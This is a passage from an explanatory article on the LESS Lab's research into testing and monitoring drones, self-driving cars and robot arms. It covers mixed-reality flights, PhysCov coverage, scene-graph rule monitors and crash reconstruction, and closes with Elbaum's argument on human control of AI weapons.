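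Mixing the data introduces errors too. The system needs the drone's exact position to draw the gate in the right place, and Hildebrandt and Elbaum used motion capture accurate to millimetres. With the GPS on the group's earlier drone, the gate could have been three metres out of place. The system produced 17 combined images per second, while the drone's camera could record 60. That was enough for this drone, whose vision software ran at most 15 times a second, but a faster drone would need more.

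Hildebrandt, Ying, Heo and Elbaum built a "haptic suit", a set of propellers that mounts on a drone and pushes it the way wind or a heavy package would. According to the LESS Lab, developers can use it to repeat a test without waiting for the right weather or building a wind tunnel.

Other groups have since built similar systems. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) applied the idea to a real car with virtual traffic and called the result the first framework of its kind, although the drone system had appeared two years earlier. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set-up that mixes depth measurements as well as camera images 50 times a second. In VizFlyt, which Srivastava, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) built for teaching, a real drone flies while software replaces its entire camera view with photorealistic images of another place.

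*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" do not specify which components are simulated. Srivastava and colleagues use this term for VizFlyt, but it can also mean a car's control unit connected to simulated inputs, with nothing moving. A test report therefore needs to list the simulated components, because a fault in the drone's vision that appears only with real images could go unnoticed in VizFlyt.

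### Altering real recordings

Vision can also be tested without flying or driving. The difficulty is the oracle, since someone usually has to label every object in an image by hand before a tester can check the software's output. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) started from real camera images that people had already labelled, and Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) did the same with scans from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. Their tools change a recording and its labels together. For example, a tool that adds a car to a street scene also labels that part of the scene as car, without human help. The LESS Lab reports that the group generated 150,000 images and more than 50,000 LiDAR scans, tested five perception systems with each set, and found errors that could have serious consequences on the road. This oracle works only if the altered scene is realistic, because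 a system that fails to recognise a car floating above the road may still recognise every real car. The LiDAR tool therefore follows rules meant to keep its changes realistic, and the group reports few false alarms.

### Deciding which tests are different

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) proposed a measure of test coverage that counts physical situations. Testers of ordinary software often count how much of the code their tests have run, but a self-driving car may run the same code on an empty road and in heavy traffic. The new measure is meant to show a developer who has run thousands of tests whether they cover different situations or repeat the same few.

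PhysCov uses a vehicle's speed and possible movements to calculate the region it could reach within a short time. It discards sensor readings from outside that region and describes the rest with a simple geometric shape. Tests that produce the same shapes count as alike, and a test that produces a new shape increases coverage. A more detailed shape distinguishes more situations but takes longer to compute.

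A vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second that can accelerate or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared covers between 5 − ½ × 2 × 1² = 4 m and 5 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 6 m in one second. If two tests are identical except that one has an obstacle 20 m ahead, PhysCov counts them as the same over that second because the vehicle can't reach the obstacle. It would count them as different if the obstacle were 5 m ahead.

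The result depends heavily on the time chosen. Over three seconds, the same vehicle could travel 24 m, so the obstacle at 20 m would matter. One second is too short for safety here. The vehicle needs 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 m to stop, so it would hit an obstacle 6.2 m ahead even if it braked at once, but the one-second region excludes that obstacle. A car may also respond to things it cannot reach for some time, such as a red light at the end of the street.

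In a study of two vehicles in two simulators, Hildebrandt and colleagues found a high positive correlation between a test set's PhysCov coverage and the number of crashes it revealed. The correlation alone is weak evidence that PhysCov is useful, because larger test sets tend to have both higher coverage and more crashes. A developer also wants to know whether choosing tests for coverage finds more failures than choosing the same number at random.

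Outside evidence on that question is mixed. Researchers who planted faults in the software of a simulated car at a junction found that tests designed to cover more situations did no better than random ones. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) instead uses coverage to decide which existing tests to run first. Across 36 sets of simulated roads, its method typically found the first failure, a car leaving the road, 78 times sooner than random ordering. The two studies used different measures from PhysCov and from each other, so they don't show how well PhysCov would do, but they suggest that coverage may be more useful for sorting a large collection of tests than for creating new ones.

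*SCOUT* (2025) argues that coverage measures such as PhysCov are hard to transfer to other vehicles because they often depend on a particular simulator or an explicit model of the surroundings. This is only partly true of PhysCov, which works from sensor readings and which the LESS Lab also tried on recordings from a real vehicle. PhysCov does require a model of how the vehicle moves, but manufacturers usually have one.

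A more serious limit is that PhysCov doesn't record what kind of object is at each position. A child and a post at the same distance may produce the same shape, although a car should slow down for the child and can usually pass the post. The group's next coverage measure distinguishes them with scene graphs, which describe a scene as objects and the relations between them.

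## Written safety rules for learned systems, and Elbaum's policy argument (2021 to 2026)

A self-driving car's neural network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. Driving rules, however, are about cars, lanes, stop signs and who reached the junction first. Nobody can write "stop before the line" as a condition on pixel values, because a stop line covers different pixels in every image.

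This limited the group's earlier work on neural-network verification, the attempt to prove that a network's output meets a condition for every input in some set. In 2021 David Shriver, Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer presented DNNV, a tool that lets developers run many existing verifiers on the same network and condition. A typical condition is that the steering angle barely changes when the pixels of one image change slightly, which does not ensure that the car will stop at stop signs.

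### From images to a verdict

In *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (2024), Toledo, Woodlief, Elbaum and Dwyer presented a runtime monitor that works on scene graphs instead of pixels. People wrote the rules for this monitor, starting from Virginia's driving code, whereas the group had inferred its drone monitors from recorded flights. Toledo's 2025 dissertation, *SD4AS*, which Elbaum supervised, explains how the monitor works.

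A scene graph generator first turns the sensor data into objects and relations. For example, the car "is in" lane 2, and a stop line "controls the traffic of" lane 2. The monitor adds the car's speed and its latest steering and acceleration commands to the graph.

It then queries the graph for facts that are either true or false. To find out if a stop line applies to the car, it compares the set of lanes the car is in with the set of lanes that stop lines control. If the sets share a lane, the fact `hasStop` is true. Another fact, `isStopped`, is true if the car's speed is almost zero.

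The rule itself is a formula over these facts in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

G((¬hasStop ∧ X hasStop) → X(hasStop U (isStopped ∨ G hasStop)))

G means "from now on", X means "in the next frame" and U means "until". Whenever a stop line starts to apply to the car, the line must keep applying until the car has stopped. The final `G hasStop` covers recordings that end before the car reaches the line.

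Software converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states and uses each frame's facts to choose the next. Suppose that a car approaches a stop line and drives over it:

| Frame | Stop line applies to the car | Car is stopped | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Nothing to do |
| 2 | Yes | No | Must stop |
| 3 | Yes | No | Must stop |
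| 4 | No | No | Violation |
| 5 | No | Yes | Violation |

By frame 4 the car has passed the line without stopping, so stopping in frame 5 is too late. If it had stopped in frame 3, the automaton would have left the "must stop" state and frame 4 would have been harmless.

### Three driving systems and nine rules

The group monitored InterFuser, TCP and LAV, the three top-ranked systems in June 2022 on a public leaderboard for the driving simulator CARLA. Each system drove ten routes. Three of the nine rules contained a number that the driving code does not specify, such as how long a car may take to cross a junction, so the group tried three values for each and ran 15 monitors in all.

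The first version of the monitor recorded only whether a run broke a rule, and it found 188 violations out of a possible 450. In 22 of the 30 runs the car failed to stop for a stop line, and in 15 it entered the opposing lane. No car followed another too closely.

*The SGSM framework*, by Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, describes an extended version that resets after each violation and can therefore count and time them. It found almost 1,400 violations in 30 runs, the longest lasting 9.25 minutes. Woodlief and colleagues also report that the systems violated 71% of properties at least once. This figure matches the first study's results, in which 32 of the 45 pairings of a driving system with a monitor had a violation. It cannot be a share of the nine rules, because no whole number out of nine gives 71%.

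Some of these violations reflect how the rule was written more than how the car drove. One rule forbids stopping without a reason, and cars broke it in 17 runs. The group found no justification for the stop in nine of those runs. In four others, the car was waiting behind a stopped vehicle more than 7 metres away, the limit the group had chosen, and in the last four, a traffic light was just changing from red. Similarly, TCP took too long to cross a junction in eight of its runs when the limit was five seconds, and in none when it was ten.

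These studies took their scene graphs from the simulator's own record of where everything was. On a real road, the monitor would have to build them from cameras and other sensors, and Toledo acknowledges that any mistake in the graph would carry over into the verdict. Under the stop-line rule, for example, if the graph generator never detects the line, the monitor reports nothing when the car drives over it. If the generator detects the line but loses it for a single frame while the car is approaching, the automaton goes straight to "violation", even if the car then stops correctly. The results are therefore good evidence of how the three systems drove in CARLA, but they don't show how reliable the monitor would be in a real car.

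Toledo later moved towards using real sensors, training vision-language models, which take images and text, to produce scene graphs from a single camera. He also built a corrector that adjusts the steering or acceleration when a violation is about to happen.

He also used the rules to train driving networks, adding a penalty whenever a network's output broke one. On simulated images from towns the network had not trained on, the penalty eliminated all 5,912 violations of a rule against steering off the right side of the road. It cut violations of four rules about acceleration by between 34% and 80%. The reduction was smallest for the rule against needless stops, probably because the network had to judge from one camera whether anything was within 25 metres.

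### Following the same vehicle over time

Virginia law forbids following another vehicle too closely. With the 2024 monitor, the group could approximate this as "the car must not be too close to a vehicle in two frames in a row". But a car that is briefly close behind a van, changes lanes and is then briefly close behind another car has followed neither of them. The monitor would still report a violation because it records only that some vehicle was too close, not which one.

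The same four researchers fixed this in *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025), where a rule can name a vehicle and refer to it again in later frames. The monitor makes a copy of the automaton for each vehicle the name could stand for. One copy then checks the van and another checks the car, and neither finds a violation. Rules that name several objects need a copy for every combination, so the monitor discards copies as soon as they can no longer lead to a violation. On the study's recordings, one rule with three named objects would have needed about 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰ copies without this and other shortcuts, but used about 10⁸ with them.

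To find out how much this matters, the group read all 207 sections of Virginia's traffic regulations and judged that 114 apply to self-driving cars. The earlier language could fully express 87 of these, and the new one can express 110. The other four are too vague to formalise, including the ban on reckless driving. Many of the gains are in right-of-way rules, which depend on who arrived first.

In another 30 runs, the three driving systems failed 34 times to yield to a vehicle that had reached the junction before them. The simulator's other vehicles failed to yield 69 times. A few staged scenarios showed how hard it is to get such rules right. In one, the monitor flagged three vehicles for going out of turn because each had stopped several metres short of the line, so under the rule they had not yet arrived. In another, it flagged an ambulance for not waiting its turn, because the section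 on arrival order makes no exception for emergencies.

The monitor can also be slow. When it checked only the self-driving car and evaluated the rules in parallel, it finished 99.6% of frames within half a second, not counting the time needed to build the graph. The slowest frame took more than 13 seconds. The amount of computation grows with the number of objects in the scene, so delays are most likely in heavy traffic.

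The paper's real-world example is a collision between a self-driving car from the company Cruise and a fire truck responding to an emergency. According to Cruise, the car recognised the truck almost immediately but had trouble predicting its path, because the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light. Better recognition alone would not have prevented the crash. A rule about yielding to emergency vehicles covers this case, but a monitor that reports the failure only after it happens is too late to help. The group suggests adding a safety margin to such rules, so that the monitor raises the alarm while the car can still react.

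### Tests that reach the rule

A clean driving record means little unless the tests put the car in the situations that the rules cover. For example, a car that never meets a stop sign can't break a rule about stop signs. Ordinary driving produces these situations slowly. *Scene Flow Specifications* cites an estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive 11 billion miles to demonstrate that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. All the self-driving cars registered in California drove 9 million miles in 2023, and at that rate, driving 11 billion miles would take about 1,200 years.

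S3C (2024), by Woodlief, Toledo, Elbaum and Dwyer, measures which situations a set of images covers. It converts each image to a scene graph, removes details that the developer considers unimportant, and groups images whose remaining graphs match. A developer can then look for groups that appear in the tests but not in the training data. Unlike PhysCov, S3C can distinguish a child from a post at the same distance.

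Choosing how much detail to keep in the graphs is difficult. With too much, almost every image forms its own group and every failure looks like a new situation, while too little puts a dangerous scene in the same group as harmless ones. Toledo therefore compared levels of detail by the share of new failures that fell into groups missing from the training data, which should be high, and the total number of groups, which should be low.

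S3C can show that a situation is missing, but someone still has to create a test for it. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates such tests from the written rules. Most rules have a "when" part and a "then" part, and STADA lists the different ways the "when" part can come true. If a rule applies when a vehicle is behind the car or to its left, there are three cases: only behind, only to the left, or vehicles in both places. For each case, STADA builds a starting scene in CARLA and plans routes that should produce that case. It also slows down vehicles ahead of the tested car and speeds up those behind, so they stay close enough to interact.

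Saha and colleagues tried this on eight rules with two driving systems, using 80 simulations for each. STADA reached 12 of the 15 physically possible situations. Random traffic reached two or three, or five with ten times as many vehicles. A method that uses a language model to write the scenarios reached only one or two, but this was a weak baseline. It used a 2023 version of GPT-4 with one attempt at each rule, and only three of its eight programs compiled.

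One of the three situations STADA missed required the car to overtake in the opposing lane, which neither driving system would do. Another required two vehicles to arrive at a junction in the same twentieth of a second. When Saha and colleagues relaxed the timing, STADA produced arrivals 0.15 and 0.40 seconds apart. They measured the situations the tests reached but not the violations that followed, so it is still unclear how many more faults the extra coverage would expose.

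### Rebuilding real crashes

Difficult tests can come from accidents as well as rules. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) turns US crash reports into CARLA simulations. The software extracts the location, crash type and each vehicle's movements from the report, and downloads the real road layout from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. Reports seldom record where the vehicles were some seconds before the impact, so a language model estimates their positions by working backwards from the speeds, angles and order of events. The software checks that these positions are on the road and that the vehicles face the right way, and prompts the model again if they do not.

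It then runs the simulation and accepts the result if the vehicles collide within 5 metres of the reported place, travel in the reported directions and hit each other close to the reported points of impact. Reports give these points as clock positions, with 12 at the front of the vehicle, and the software allows an error of two positions, or 60 degrees.

Of 100 randomly chosen reports, 52 became working scenarios. The software rejected 17 because CARLA's map converter flattens bridges and tunnels, and 18 because they were incomplete or gave an inconsistent location. Another 13 produced a simulation without a collision. All 52 working scenarios involve two vehicles, and most are head-on crashes (23) or crashes at an angle (19).

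The road layouts are real, but the seconds before each crash are a plausible reconstruction. The reports describe road accidents in general rather than failures of self-driving software, and Salsabil and Elbaum did not test a driving system on the reconstructed crashes. A driving system might easily avoid many of these crashes but have others that no human driver would. TRACE supplies realistic tests, but the Cruise collision is more direct evidence of how self-driving software fails on the road.

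### Robot arms that finish the job unsafely

The same kind of rule applies to robots that handle objects. Developers usually judge a robot arm by whether it completes its task, but an arm can serve a meal and still contaminate a clean bowl by touching it after raw meat. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Georgia Tech and Virginia that includes Elbaum, presents ten rule templates in temporal logic, drawing on US workplace-safety and food-hygiene guidance. One forbids a contaminated robot from touching clean objects until it has cleaned up. Others require a stable grip until release, or forbid reaching into a half-open drawer.

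The rules refer to properties such as "fragile" or "raw" instead of particular objects, so one rule about raw food covers both chicken and beef. Huang and colleagues used the rules to monitor seven neural networks that control robot arms, on 90 simulated tasks with 50 attempts at each. They divided the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, because otherwise a robot that hardly moves would look safe.

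On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, the networks that succeeded more often were safer, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations. On RoboCasa365, a set of more complex kitchen tasks, the correlation was +0.66, and Huang and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the most capable networks can be the least safe. The evidence is thin, because the kitchen comparison included only five networks and the correlation was not statistically significant.

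Their comparison of individual attempts is stronger. Failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones, so successful attempts tend to be safer. But successful attempts still broke rules, and those violations would not be counted in a score based only on finished tasks. In tasks that involved plating or serving food, successful attempts had more violations per occasion than attempts overall, about 0.10 compared with 0.06.

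SafeManip also uses exact positions and contacts from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate from its sensors whether an object is slipping or a bowl is clean. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a later benchmark for robot arms, lists SafeManip among the closest earlier work and identifies the same gap in testing. It criticises several other safety tests for checking single moments, which makes it hard to express rules about order.

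### Human control of AI weapons

Elbaum spent ten months as the first technologist in residence at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In December 2024 he and Jonathan Panter published "AI Weapons and the Dangerous Illusion of Human Control" in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that people will not be able to control autonomous weapons effectively in wartime. The AI models in these weapons are often too sophisticated for even well-trained operators to supervise, and armed forces plan to use so many of the weapons, at such speed, that nobody could intervene meaningfully.

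In *My sabbatical at CFR*, Elbaum adds that the belief in human control could put democracies at a disadvantage against less scrupulous opponents. He and Panter want governments to build human input and values into the weapons now, because people make poor choices under the pressure of war.

A few weeks earlier, Elbaum had described the general limits of AI models in a talk that the Council published as *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A network that reads handwriting might give a shape a 51% chance of being a 5 and a 49% chance of being an S, and it will still answer "5". Models also make mistakes when their data are incomplete or an input is unlike anything they were trained on. Elbaum had asked Microsoft's Copilot how many people worked at the Council, and it answered 457. When he asked again from his phone, with typing mistakes, it answered between 1,000 and 5,000.

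The Center for a New American Security, another US think tank, put more weight on testing, arguing in March 2025 that better test and evaluation could make military AI dependable. Better testing addresses the worry about unreliable models more fully than the worry about control. Testers can measure how often a weapon does what its designers intended, but if no operator can step in during a battle, the designers have to decide in advance how the weapon should act in any situation that arises.
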